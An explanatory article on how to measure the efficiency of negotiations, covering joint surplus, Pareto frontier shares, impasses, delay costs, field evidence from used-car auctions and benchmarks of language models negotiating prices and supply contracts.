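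Rescaling each side's points to run from 0 to 1 removes the effect of doubling, but it assumes that each party's best result matters equally. That is a strange assumption if the parts are vital to the buyer and the order is a minor one for the supplier. Without a shared unit, it seems better to report the frontier share, the count score and how much both sides could have gained at once. For the middle deal, that gain is 10 points each.

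### When price is the only issue

For the seller who would accept $200 and the buyer who would pay $230, the joint surplus is $30 at any price, because the price cancels out of the sum:

(230 − price) + (price − 200) = 30

Every price in the zone is Pareto efficient, so the pair can lose joint value only by failing to trade, by trading late, or by trading when the seller needs more than the buyer would pay. If the seller needed $230 and the buyer would pay only $200, a sale at any price would destroy $30. With the original limits, a sale at $240 would leave the buyer $10 worse off than not trading but still produce the full $30 of joint surplus, which is another reason to count below-fallback agreements separately.

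Some benchmarks report one side's share of the zone. By that measure the seller gets 33 percent at $210 and 83 percent at $225, but no value is lost at either price. Negotiation researchers call the total gain "value created" and one party's part of it "value claimed". A seller's share of the zone measures value claimed, which may matter a great deal to whoever employs the seller but doesn't show whether the pair bargained efficiently.

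The same is true when there are several issues. Zhu and colleagues define a party's pie share as its own surplus divided by the joint surplus of the deal actually signed. A high price with fast delivery gives the buyer 30 points out of 60, and the middle deal gives it 20 out of 40, so its pie share is 50 percent in both. A buyer that gains 15 points out of 20 would have a higher share, 75 percent, but fewer points than in either deal. The measure also gives odd results outside the zone. At (100, 0) the buyer's share is 175 percent and the supplier's is −75 percent, and for an impasse the share is undefined (0 ÷ 0).

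Their leaderboard is based on these shares. A statistical model estimates each language model's skill and predicts a pie share from the difference between the two negotiators' skills, adjusting for who speaks first and which role each plays. After these adjustments, two equally skilled models should split the surplus evenly, whatever its size. The ratings would therefore not change if every model became better at finding trades but the split stayed the same.

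To measure value created, Zhu and colleagues instead have copies of one model negotiate with each other and compare the joint surplus with the maximum. The results can look quite different from those of contests between different models. They count Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model since superseded, among the frontier models in their multi-issue contests, but copies of it negotiating a job offer realised only 80.0 percent of the attainable surplus, significantly less than pairs of business students. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 realised 96.0 percent. The contests used other exercises, so the comparison can't show that Claude gave up joint value to win a larger share. Still, a firm should know which kind of score it is looking at before choosing a model.

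### Leaving out the failed talks

Tripp and Sondak evaluate impasse rates and Pareto efficiency in the same paper. Keeping the two together makes statistical sense, because a researcher who studies only signed deals drops the pairs that failed to reach a deal, and those pairs are rarely a random sample.

Suppose ten pairs of students negotiate the price-and-delivery purchase. Five sign at (60, 60) and five at (50, 50), so their average joint surplus is 50. Another ten pairs have taken a course that urges them to hold out for better terms. Five of these also sign at (60, 60). The other five would have signed at (50, 50) without the course, but instead they reach no deal.

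| | Untrained pairs | Trained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 10 | 5 |
| Average joint surplus, agreements only | 50 | 60 |
| Frontier share | 50% | 100% |
| Average joint surplus, all pairs | 50 | 30 |

The course helped no pair find a better deal, and it led half of them to an impasse when they would otherwise have reached a deal. If the researcher drops the impasses, the course still seems to have improved the deals, because the groups that random assignment made comparable are no longer comparable.

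Leaving out even a few impasses can affect a comparison. In *When less is more*, Arnold and O'Connor had 312 undergraduates negotiate over either three issues or seven, with the same maximum number of points. Eight pairs, or 5 percent, reached no agreement and were left out of the later analyses. In the remaining pairs, students with seven issues earned 737 points on average, compared with 789 for those with three. Counting each impasse as zero would widen this 52-point gap to 126 if all eight occurred in the seven-issue group, and would put the seven-issue students 23 points ahead if all eight occurred in the three-issue group. The true effect probably lies well inside that range, but it can't be calculated from the published averages.

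Including impasses means assigning them a value, and the choice of value can affect the result. Warsitzka had 73 pairs negotiate over either five or nine issues, with the same total at stake. Two of the nine-issue pairs ran out of time with some issues unresolved, and he first gave them zero for those issues. The nine-issue group then averaged 111,083 points of joint profit, against 115,865 for the five-issue group. He repeated the analysis using the lowest joint profit the two pairs could have got by agreeing on the unresolved issues. The gap shrank by almost a third but remained statistically significant. A test with stated fallbacks leaves less room for choice, because each party receives its fallback if they reach an impasse.

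### Splitting the total loss

Once the failed talks are back in, the evaluator can divide the total loss according to how each negotiation ended:

total loss = S* for every impasse + (S* − S) for every below-fallback deal + (S* − S) for every other deal

If no acceptable package exists, S* is zero. An impasse then adds nothing to the loss, while any deal belongs in the middle term.

Ten pairs might produce the following results in the purchase, where 600 points of joint surplus are available.

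| Outcome | Pairs | Loss per pair | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Below fallback, at (100, 0) | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Poor terms, at (50, 50) | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Best deal, at (60, 60) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The pairs lose 220 points and realise 63 percent of the attainable surplus. More than half of the loss comes from the two impasses, so teaching everyone to trade price against delivery would recover at most 80 points. An evaluator who reported only the frontier share would report 50 percent and would count the deal at (100, 0) as one of the four successes.

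The joint figure understates what went wrong in that deal. The pair lost 20 points relative to the best package, but the supplier lost 30 relative to walking away, which the joint figure offsets against the buyer's gain of 70. If the buyer's points were doubled, the joint loss would be negative, because the deal's joint surplus of 110 would exceed the maximum of 100 among acceptable deals. So it makes sense to report the shortfall of the party left worse off alongside the joint loss.

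Averaging shares across negotiations can also give a different result from pooling their points. Suppose one pair realises all of a possible 600 points and another realises none of a possible 60. The average of their shares is 50 percent, but together they realised 600 of 660 points, or 91 percent. The figures differ because the average gives both negotiations equal weight, while pooling weights them by the points available. A firm that wants to know how much money its agents lose needs the pooled figure.

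### A baseline for the score

A score of 67 percent for the middle deal sounds respectable. But a package drawn at random from the five acceptable ones has an average joint surplus of 44, which is 73 percent. The middle deal is worse than the average draw. An evaluator can build this into the score:

score above baseline = (S − random average) ÷ (S* − random average)

The best deal scores 1, a random package scores 0 on average, and the middle deal scores (40 − 44) ÷ (60 − 44) = −0.25. The middle deal's score depends on which packages count as acceptable. If both sides must strictly gain, only three packages remain, with an average joint surplus of 40, and the middle deal scores 0.

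The frontier share needs a baseline even more. Three of the five acceptable packages are on the frontier, so random choice would score 60 percent, or 33 percent under the stricter rule. It would score about 1 percent in the tests by Li and colleagues and nearly 100 percent in some games. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) examined a negotiation game for language models with 720 possible deals. With the payoffs as they stand, 705 of those deals lie on the frontier. Under the game's rule, the parties get their fallbacks when a deal is unacceptable, so the unacceptable deals drop off the frontier but almost all the acceptable ones stay on it. The study concludes that the models collectively need only find an acceptable deal, because after that one party can hardly gain without another losing.

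This tends to happen when many parties negotiate. One package dominates another only if nobody objects to the change, and each extra party might object. *Rethinking Pareto-efficiency and joint feasibility* (Metcalfe, 2000) studied two multiparty negotiations and found that about half of the outcomes were Pareto efficient, while less than 1 percent were jointly feasible. A frontier share of 50 percent would be poor evidence of skill in such a setting.

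Count scores are nearly always high, because most other packages are better for one side and worse for the other. A random acceptable package in the purchase scores 0.93 on average. In the five-issue example from the previous section, 546 of the 3,125 packages dominate the deal that takes the middle option on every issue. That deal loses half of the joint surplus but scores 0.83.

In a further experiment, Warsitzka compared four groups totaling 180 pairs. Two groups negotiated over the same total value, one with five issues and the other with nine. In the other two, he doubled both the maximum joint profit and the value of a simple compromise, in one group by adding options to each issue and in the other by making the parties' priorities differ more. The two percentages below are calculated using his maximum and compromise values.

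| Group | Joint profit | Share of the maximum | Share of the possible gain over compromise | Count score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five issues | 114,705 | 91% | 65% | 0.977 |
| Nine issues | 110,432 | 88% | 51% | 0.960 |
| Nine issues, more options | 215,522 | 86% | 43% | 0.948 |
| Nine issues, stronger priorities | 224,913 | 89% | 58% | 0.966 |

The group with more options had much more to gain, so although it earned nearly twice as much as the five-issue group, it did worst on every relative measure. The percentages also depend on the baseline. They range from 43 to 65 percent when measured from the compromise, which a pair can reach without learning anything about each other's priorities. Without that baseline, they range from 86 to 91 percent, which makes all the groups seem to have done well and hardly differed.

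Negotiators could not pick a random acceptable package themselves, because they would need both payoff tables to know which packages are acceptable. Such a package is a fair comparison for the terms of signed deals, but it never ends in an impasse, so it has an unfair advantage when the score includes failed talks.

### The cost of delay

So far a deal has been worth the same whenever the parties sign it. If waiting is costly, the evaluator can multiply the surplus by a discount factor, δ, for every round after the first. A deal signed in round t then yields a surplus of δ^(t−1) × S, and the loss has two parts:

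S* − δ^(t−1) × S = (S* − S) + (1 − δ^(t−1)) × S

The first part is the loss from poor terms and the second is the loss from delay. With δ at 0.9, a middle deal signed in the third round loses 20 points to poor terms and 7.6 to delay. The best deal signed in the third round is worth 48.6, slightly less than the 50 from signing at (80, 30) immediately. A pair that searches longer for a better package may therefore score lower.

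This version assumes that the fallbacks lose value at the same rate as the deals. If the buyer and supplier can still get their full 30 points elsewhere at any time, the best deal in the third round gives each only 48.6 − 30 = 18.6 points of surplus, or 37.2 together. After seven rounds of delay, that deal would be worth less to both than walking away. An evaluator has to state which version applies, because a long negotiation can eliminate the ZOPA when the fallbacks keep their value.

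The designer often chooses the discount factor. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, use theirs as a stress test, not as an estimate of anyone's impatience. Their models captured 95.4 percent of the attainable surplus in supply-chain contracts before discounting, and delay then removed between 21 and 34 percent of it, depending on the discount factors. Because this range is so wide, a report should also give the undiscounted figure.

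Balakrishnan, Patton and Wilken (2016), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring the Efficiency of Negotiated Exchanges between Buyers and Sellers*, argue that efficiency should account for all the resources used to reach a deal, not only time, and for how the parties feel about it. They propose data envelopment analysis, which compares the resources each pair used and the results it achieved with those of the best-performing pairs in the sample. This method can include several kinds of resource without assigning a monetary value to each. But because its standard comes from the sample, a pair can look efficient merely because the others did badly. The payoff tables avoid this problem because they show what was possible even if no pair achieved it.

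## How much do human negotiators leave unclaimed?

The pairs in Warsitzka's experiment had no conflict outside the exercise, yet on average they left 9 to 14 percent of the possible joint profit unclaimed.

No single percentage holds for people in general, because the loss depends on the exercise. Adding issues, for example, gives a pair more to trade but also more to work out. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger. *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?* (Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of this question that pools 353 studies of joint gains and 195 of impasse rates. The experiments by Arnold and O'Connor and by Warsitzka both favoured fewer issues.

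### When both sides want the same thing

Some of the waste occurs on issues where both parties want the same outcome, such as contract length in the five-issue purchase. Thompson and Hrebec (1996) reviewed 32 experiments in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* and concluded that "lose-lose agreements", in which the parties miss a shared interest of this kind, are pervasive.

A lose-lose agreement is easy to detect, because the evaluator only has to check the issue on which both sides want the same outcome and doesn't need to calculate the Pareto frontier. It is also harder to excuse than a missed trade, because the negotiators only have to find out that they agree. To trade price against delivery, each side has to discover that the other's priorities differ from its own and then give something up.

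Negotiators often miss outcomes that both sides would prefer because they assume their interests conflict. Thompson and Hastie, in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most people enter a negotiation expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Suppose a buyer and a supplier both want a long contract, but each believes the other wants a short one. The buyer may offer a medium-length contract as a concession, and the supplier may accept it.

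Thompson and Hrebec also report that people sometimes settle for the worse outcome even when they know their interests are compatible, so the false assumption can't be the whole explanation. One possible reason is that negotiators misrepresent their preferences as a tactic. A buyer who knows both sides want a long contract might pretend to prefer a short one, hoping to "give in" later in return for a lower price. If the supplier believes her and offers a shorter contract as a favour, both end up with a shorter contract than they wanted.

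### Why people walk away

Impasses are harder to study in the laboratory because experimenters influence how many occur. In *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses*, Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier (2023) point out that some experiments reward participants for agreeing, while others leave an extremely narrow bargaining zone. Impasse rates in experiments are typically lower than one would expect in the field. Experiments are therefore more useful for finding what causes impasses than for estimating how common they are.

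Mertes and colleagues tested one suspected cause, a partner who demands a lot and concedes little. Earlier studies produced mixed results, with only 16 to 24 participants per condition and partners who exchanged nothing but numbers. In the new experiment, participants negotiated with a confederate of the researchers who made concessions in different patterns.

Small concessions made an impasse more likely. They could do so by making the likely deal worth less, or by breaking the social rule that people should return what others give them. The patterns allowed the researchers to separate these explanations, and the cause was the loss of value rather than the broken rule. Participants also became angry and decided that the other side did not really want a deal, and a statistical analysis linked the additional impasses to these reactions. The evidence that anger itself ended the talks is weaker,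 because the researchers controlled the concessions but not the anger.

Two people who both want a fair deal may also fail to agree if each has an idea of fairness that favors themselves, which psychologists call a self-serving bias. *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* gives the example of spouses, who overestimate their own contributions to chores such as cleaning the house and making breakfast.

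In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money until they settled. Participants' views of a fair outcome tended to favor their own side, and the more biased a pair was, the longer its strike lasted. Even pairs that eventually settled therefore lost value through delay.

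Stubborn people might both hold biased views and refuse to settle, so a link of this kind doesn't prove that the bias causes the conflict. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments that address this problem. In a series of mock legal disputes, the researchers randomly assigned people to be plaintiff or defendant and gave them information about the case. Stubborn people were therefore equally likely to be on either side, so a systematic difference between the sides' views of fairness must come from the role. Babcock and Loewenstein trace the bias to selective evaluation of the information. They also report that reducing the bias reduced the number of impasses, which is good evidence that it was causing some of them.

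They found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. This evidence is more realistic but less conclusive, because a union may call a salary fair to help its case, and a history of bad relations in a district could cause both biased opinions and failed talks.

### Overrating the fallback

People may also disagree about what will happen if they don't reach a deal. Suppose the buyer and the supplier in the nine-package purchase have true fallbacks of 30 points each, but each believes it could get 65 elsewhere. No package gives both 65, so they walk away and end up with 30 each. Both decisions were sensible given what each side believed, but an evaluator who uses the true fallbacks will correctly record a loss of 60 points.

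Dickinson shows in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes* that optimism is difficult to distinguish from a taste for risk. In the paper's example, a bargainer has an even chance of getting 100 or 200 if the talks fail. Someone who is indifferent to risk and knows the odds will accept any offer of at least 150. Someone who dislikes risk might accept about 146. But if the second person also thinks the chance of getting 200 is 54 percent, she too will hold out for 150, and an observer can't tell from their bargaining which of them is optimistic.

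Dickinson therefore measured the two separately. Subjects first chose between safe and risky options in ten pairs of lotteries, which revealed their attitude to risk. Each then bargained with the same anonymous partner for 15 rounds, and Dickinson measured what they expected to get if they failed to agree. The average subject disliked risk but was optimistic. Optimistic bargainers were significantly more likely to end in a dispute, while attitudes to risk had no statistically detectable effect on the dispute rate. He concludes that clarifying the consequences of an impasse is more likely to increase settlements than keeping them uncertain in the hope of frightening people into a deal.

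People can also be too keen to agree. In *Agreement Attraction and Impasse Aversion*, participants chose an option that was worse for them significantly more often when it was labeled "Agreement" than when it was labeled "Option A". They also avoided a better option more often when it was labeled "Impasse" instead of "Option B". In a face-to-face negotiation, a substantial proportion accepted a deal worth less than their best alternative.

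### Failed sales of used cars

The eBay figure that Schweinsberg et al. cite does not show how many of the failed negotiations should have succeeded. *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) estimates that number for another market, the wholesale auctions where American car dealers buy used cars. The data cover about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010.

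The seller first sets a secret reserve price. Dealers then bid until only one is left. If the final bid is below the reserve, the highest bidder can negotiate with the seller, usually by phone through the auction house. The final bid counts as the buyer's opening offer, and the seller can accept it, end the talks or ask for more. No experimenter assigns the payoffs, so Larsen has to infer the buyers' and sellers' reservation values from their behavior.

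The auction provides the information about buyers. A dealer should keep bidding until the price exceeds what the car is worth to him, so the bidding stops at the second-highest bidder's value. Larsen adjusts the prices for differences between cars, such as model, age and mileage, and then uses a formula to recover the values of all bidders. With two bidders, the formula is

share of auction prices below v = 2F − F²

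where F is the share of bidders who value the car at less than v. If 75 percent of comparable auctions end below $6,000, then F is 0.5, and half of the bidders value such a car at less than $6,000.

Sellers are more difficult, because the reserve price may be higher than the least they would take. Larsen relies on their response to the opening offer. A seller who accepts $6,000 presumably values the car at no more than that, and one who ends the talks values it at no less. A seller who asks for more could be in either position. This gives a range:

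share who accept ≤ share of sellers who value the car at no more than the offer ≤ 1 − share who end the talks

Suppose that, at an offer of $6,000, half of the sellers accept, 20 percent end the talks and the remaining 30 percent ask for more. Then between 50 and 80 percent of sellers value the car at $6,000 or less. (Cases in which the buyer declines to negotiate widen the range in the same way.)

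Larsen combines these estimates with the record of which negotiations succeeded, then compares the result with an ideal market, where a sale occurs whenever the buyer values the car more than the seller does. He does this separately for cars sold by dealers and cars sold by large institutions such as banks and rental companies.

| | Sold by dealers | Sold by institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that fail | about 35% | about 35% |
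| Negotiations that fail although a sale would benefit both | 17–23% | 20–24% |
| Share of failures that were avoidable in this sense | 49–64% | 58–69% |
| Share of attainable surplus lost | 17–23% | 12–20% |

For dealers' cars, the loss is between $422 and $1,139 per negotiation. A sale would have benefited both sides in 82 to 87 percent of these negotiations. Between 21 and 26 percent of those beneficial sales were missed, which is the impasse rate defined in the previous section. The share of surplus lost is slightly lower, which suggests that the missed sales were worth somewhat less than the average beneficial sale.

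Private information makes some loss unavoidable under any bargaining procedure, but Larsen estimates this loss at only $9 to $59 per negotiation. The rest may come from the exchange of offers by phone or from the way dealers habitually use it, and his estimates can't separate the two. *Intermediaries in Bargaining* (Larsen, Lu and Zhang, 2021) provides some evidence that how the talks are conducted matters. Among the employees who relay the offers, high performers were 22 percent more likely to close a deal than low performers. The high performers helped buyers and sellers agree faster, and did not simply push reluctant parties to continue.

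### How far to trust the field estimate

With payoff tables, an evaluator can calculate what a particular pair of negotiators lost. Larsen can't say whether any particular failed sale was a mistake, because he estimates how values are distributed among buyers and sellers, not the value each person placed on a car. More data would not narrow his range of 49 to 64 percent to a single number, because much of its width comes from sellers who make a counteroffer, and their reservation values remain uncertain however many of them he observes. Sampling error widens the plausible range a little.

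The estimate also depends on Larsen's assumptions that each person's value is independent of the others' once everyone has seen the car, and that all the negotiations in each group follow the same pattern of strategic behaviour. He also holds fixed what each side would get by trying again another day. A dealer who fails to buy one car can bid on a similar one next week, so the buyer's "value" here is what the car is worth to him minus the value of that second chance. The loss is therefore what one pair would have gained by trading that day. The estimate doesn't cover how a permanent improvement in the bargaining might change the value of waiting.

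The percentages may not hold in other markets, because the auction selects the most eager buyer before the talks begin. When Larsen simulated negotiations between a seller and a randomly chosen buyer, the loss rose to between 39 and 45 percent of the attainable surplus. He also cites a study of ransom negotiations that estimated a loss of 14 percent.

The field study has one advantage over the laboratory, because the dealers were bargaining with their own money rather than for points. But its method assumes that a seller never walks away from an opening offer above her value. If an angry seller rejected such an offer, Larsen would infer that she values the car highly. He would then count impasses like some of those Mertes and colleagues produced in the laboratory as sensible refusals, and his estimate of avoidable failures would be too low.

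## How often do language models miss a deal that exists?

The car dealers in Larsen's study missed between 21 and 26 percent of the sales that would have benefited both sides. Language models have recently done better in simple tests. Five models from 2025 missed about 6 percent of the available deals when they haggled over consumer goods, and stronger models missed none when they negotiated a supply contract. The comparison favors the models because they lose nothing by continuing to negotiate, while a dealer has other cars to buy and calls to make. An agent can also avoid missing any deals just by agreeing to everything.

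### Two opposite errors

Suppose a seller's agent has a minimum of $200 and accepts whatever it is first offered. Its impasse rate is zero. If the buyer opens at $150, it sells at a loss of $50, whether or not the buyer would have paid more. An agent that rejects every offer never sells at a loss, but it misses every good deal. An evaluator who reports the impasse rate, the share of possible deals that were missed, therefore also needs the rate of false deals:

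false deals = agreements ÷ negotiations with no ZOPA

Combining the two rates into one accuracy figure hides the problem, because that figure also depends on how many negotiations have a ZOPA. Over 600 negotiations, a pair that always agrees is right 67 percent of the time if 400 have a ZOPA and 83 percent of the time if 500 do.

Even when a zone of possible agreement (ZOPA) exists, agreements that leave a party worse off than its fallback need a separate count. If a seller accepts $150 from a buyer who would have paid $230, the sale counts as a successful deal even if the seller's fallback was worth more than $150.

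### Haggling with and without a ZOPA

Bergemann and colleagues measured all of these. In their game, the seller posts a price, the buyer responds, and the two alternate for up to ten rounds. On its turn a model can make an offer, accept or reject one, send a message, look up past prices or quit. Neither side knows the other's limit, so neither knows whether a deal is possible.

The five models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself, which makes 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings, 400 with a ZOPA and 200 without one. The last two columns below give the share of listings without a ZOPA on which the model itself accepted a price beyond its limit.

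| Model | Missed deals as buyer | Missed deals as seller | Own false deals as buyer | Own false deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.0% | 4.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% |

Where a ZOPA existed, each model went beyond its own limit in less than 1 percent of negotiations, so bad deals hardly inflate the number of successes.

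These averages depend on the opponents. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 17 percent of the available deals when it bought from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but half as many when it bought from o3. Two copies of o3 missed less than 1 percent.

As a seller, o3 missed the fewest deals. It opened at about three times its minimum, while the other models opened at about twice theirs, but it then conceded quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly than any other seller and missed the most deals. Among buyers, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest, ended its talks soonest and missed by far the most deals. Five models are too few to establish causes, but the results count against the idea that a soft negotiator at least closes its deals.

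The false deals are even more concentrated. The published percentages imply that sellers accepted a price below their minimum in 55 of the 5,000 negotiations without a ZOPA, and that o3 was the buyer in 50 of those 55. As a seller, GPT-4.1 did this in 23 of its 200 negotiations with o3 (11.5 percent) and never with any other buyer, so its average of 2.3 percent doesn't match its rate with any individual buyer. Gemini 2.5 Flash likewise made 19 false deals with o3 and none with any other buyer.

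Bergemann and colleagues suggest that o3's aggressive bargaining pressured weaker sellers into these deals. A model that reliably walks away from four opponents may not walk away from a fifth, so testing only against easy opponents can make a model look more reliable than it is. An evaluator who checked only whether o3 respected its own limit would also have missed the problem, because a price below the seller's minimum can still be within the buyer's limit.

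### What training did to the two errors

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They first trained the models to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself, then used reinforcement learning with GPT-4.1 as the opponent. In this second stage, a model played each scenario eight times, and the training strengthened whatever it had done in the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

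The results against GPT-4.1 were as follows.

| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deals, 8B as buyer | 30.0% | 13.8% | 30.3% |
| Missed deals, 8B as seller | 20.0% | 29.8% | 21.8% |
| Missed deals, 14B as buyer | 2.8% | 28.3% | 4.5% |
| Missed deals, 14B as seller | 2.8% | 50.8% | 1.0% |
| Own false deals, 8B as seller | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
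| Own false deals, 14B as seller | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. The 8B buyer had been so weak that this helped it on every measure, but the 14B seller began to miss half of the available deals. When the seller did make a deal, it got 58 percent of the surplus, up from 39 percent. Multiplied by the deal rates, those shares come to about 29 percent of the available surplus after imitation, down from 38 percent before, assuming the missed deals were worth about as much as the others. So the seller's employer was probably worse off too, even though a report on signed deals alone would show a large improvement.

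Reinforcement learning reversed most of this because its reward taught the models to close. Apart from credit for valid commands and consistent offers, a model received its share of the surplus if it made an acceptable deal and nothing otherwise. For the seller with a minimum of $200, accepting an offer of $210 earns a reward and quitting earns none. If the offer is $150, accepting and quitting both earn nothing. Closing is therefore never worse than quitting, so a model that is unsure whether an offer is acceptable does better to accept it.

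The 8B seller's false deals went back to 4.0 percent, as expected. Against o3-mini, an OpenAI model it had not trained against, they rose from 4.0 percent before any training to 6.5 percent. The 14B seller had the same reward and kept its false deals at or below 0.3 percent, so the reward's flaw doesn't always do damage. Two models are too few to tell whether size protected the larger one. Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for deals beyond the model's limit, which would at least make quitting the better choice at $150.

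### Negotiating a supply contract

Liang and Xu tested newer models in a game where a good deal always exists. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate the size of the order and the total payment, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed after ten rounds. The buyer knows whether demand will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

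The experiment has a factorial design, which means that it covers every combination of the conditions it varies. There are two levels of demand, two choices of who proposes first, and four pairs of discount factors, one factor for each side. That makes 16 combinations. Nine models each negotiated with a copy of themselves 15 times in every combination, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. They came from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, and Liang and Xu sorted them into three tiers:

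- Flagship: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.
- Mid-tier: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B.
- Baseline: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-14B.

The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side's strategy is the best response to the other's and each side updates its beliefs by the rules of probability after every move. If the buyer goes first, its offer reveals its demand, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller goes first, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in the second round. Ideal bargainers would therefore always reach a deal, after 1.25 rounds on average.

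Efficiency here means the share of attainable joint surplus that the pair captures. The payment only moves money between the two firms, so the joint surplus depends on the quantity. With high demand, the best order is 80 units, which is worth about $2,160 to the pair. An order of 60 units is worth about $1,795, so a pair that agrees on 60 loses 17 percent of the surplus, even if both firms make a profit.

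| | Flagship | Mid-tier | Baseline | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Agreements below a party's fallback | 0.0% | 0.6% | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| Average rounds | 3.25 | 2.93 | 2.75 | 2.98 |
| Efficiency, ignoring delay | 98.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 95.4% |
| Efficiency, counting delay | 65.3% | 68.0% | 65.4% | 66.2% |
| Points lost to failed talks | 0.00 | 0.14 | 3.19 | 1.11 |
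| Points lost to below-fallback deals | 0.00 | 0.02 | 1.65 | 0.56 |
| Points lost to poor terms | 1.11 | 3.43 | 4.13 | 2.89 |

None of the flagship models' 720 negotiations failed. The models lost 1.11 percentage points of efficiency, all because they agreed on the wrong quantity. Liang and Xu also ran 1,440 negotiations between flagships from different companies, and all of them ended in agreement, so the result doesn't depend on both sides being copies of one model with the same habits. If flagships missed more than about one deal in 700, 2,160 negotiations without a failure would be unlikely.

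The baseline models' agreement rate overstates how well they negotiated. In 19.2 percent of their agreements, one firm did worse than its fallback and could expect a loss, although the models had been instructed to reject such contracts. Only about 78 percent of their negotiations ended in a deal that both firms should have signed. The bad agreements are false successes of the kind an always-agreeing agent produces. They lowered efficiency by only 1.65 points, because an excessive payment makes one firm poorer and the other richer by the same amount.

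GPT-4o-mini made most of these deals. They made up 36.2 percent of its agreements, compared with 20.0 percent for Qwen2.5-14B, which had the second-highest rate. Neither is a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a reasoning model, and its rate was 2.9 percent. The two worst models are also the oldest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other improvements in newer models.

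When surplus is discounted for delay, the stronger models lose their advantage. The flagships found better contracts but took longer, and all three tiers ended up with about two thirds of the possible surplus, compared with 96.4 percent for the equilibrium. On these figures, delay reduces the models' share of the possible surplus by about 29 percentage points, and failed talks reduce it by about 1. However, the discounting is only a stress test, and a round of conversation between models takes seconds. Unless a person has to approve each offer, the figures that ignore delay are probably closer to what a firm would lose.

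When the models could exchange only numbers, without messages, the agreement rate fell from 98.9 to 96.4 percent, so missed deals became about three times as common.

The flagship models' perfect record establishes that they can close a deal when they have enough information to know one exists. The two studies don't establish that these models have solved the problem that o3 and its rivals still had. The supply-contract prompt discloses the costs, the resale price and both possible levels of demand, so the seller can work out that a profitable contract exists whichever buyer it faces, and it never has a good reason to give up. In the haggling game, giving up was right for a third of the listings, and a cautious model would sometimes quit when it should have continued. A harder test would mix possible and impossible deals, with opponents as forceful as o3.

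### What has changed since GPT-4

Earlier language models usually missed deals that existed. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) had models negotiate over one or two issues, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Each model had a private payoff table, wrote itself a note before every message, and got nothing if the talks failed. Meta's LLaMA 2 models failed the entry test, which required a model to reach agreement with a copy of itself at least once in ten attempts at a single-issue game.

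Davidson and colleagues counted a "soft" agreement when the offers in the two sides' private notes matched, and a "hard" one when both sides also used a set phrase to declare agreement. GPT-4, negotiating with itself, reached soft agreement in 28 percent of games and hard agreement in 19 percent, using an average of 9.6 of the 10 rounds. The older GPT-3.5 did better, with 46 percent soft agreement and 40 percent hard. Anthropic's Claude 2 had the highest rate of soft agreement, at 61 percent.

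The rate of agreement rose from about a quarter to 100 percent in two generations of OpenAI's flagship models, but this may overstate the improvement in bargaining, because some of GPT-4's failures may have had little to do with bargaining. GPT-4 followed instructions about format and length better than any other model in the test, and its offers were the most consistent with its own notes, yet it was near the bottom on agreement. Claude 2 reached soft agreement in 61 percent of games and hard agreement in 26 percent, so in many games the two sides settled on the same terms but didn't say so in the required words.

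Later tests made it easier to finish a negotiation. Bergemann and colleagues gave their models a command for accepting an offer, and Liang and Xu gave theirs a field for writing "accept". With that field, even GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from 2024, must have reached agreement in at least 90 percent of its negotiations, since the whole baseline tier had only 23 failures. Clearer rules probably account for a good part of the improvement, and better models for the rest. The games also differ in what the parties negotiate about, so the old and new rates can't be read as a trend.

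### Where deals still go missing

When two flagship models negotiate and both know a deal is possible, they now fail to reach one so rarely that the failure rate no longer distinguishes one model from another. OpenAI and Google have since replaced the flagships that Liang and Xu tested, and the newer models could do worse if their training rewarded holding out for better terms, as imitation did for the 14B seller.

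Smaller models are the clearest exception. Before training, the 8B version of Qwen3 missed 30 percent of the available deals as a buyer. Firms that want to run thousands of negotiations cheaply may well choose models of that size.

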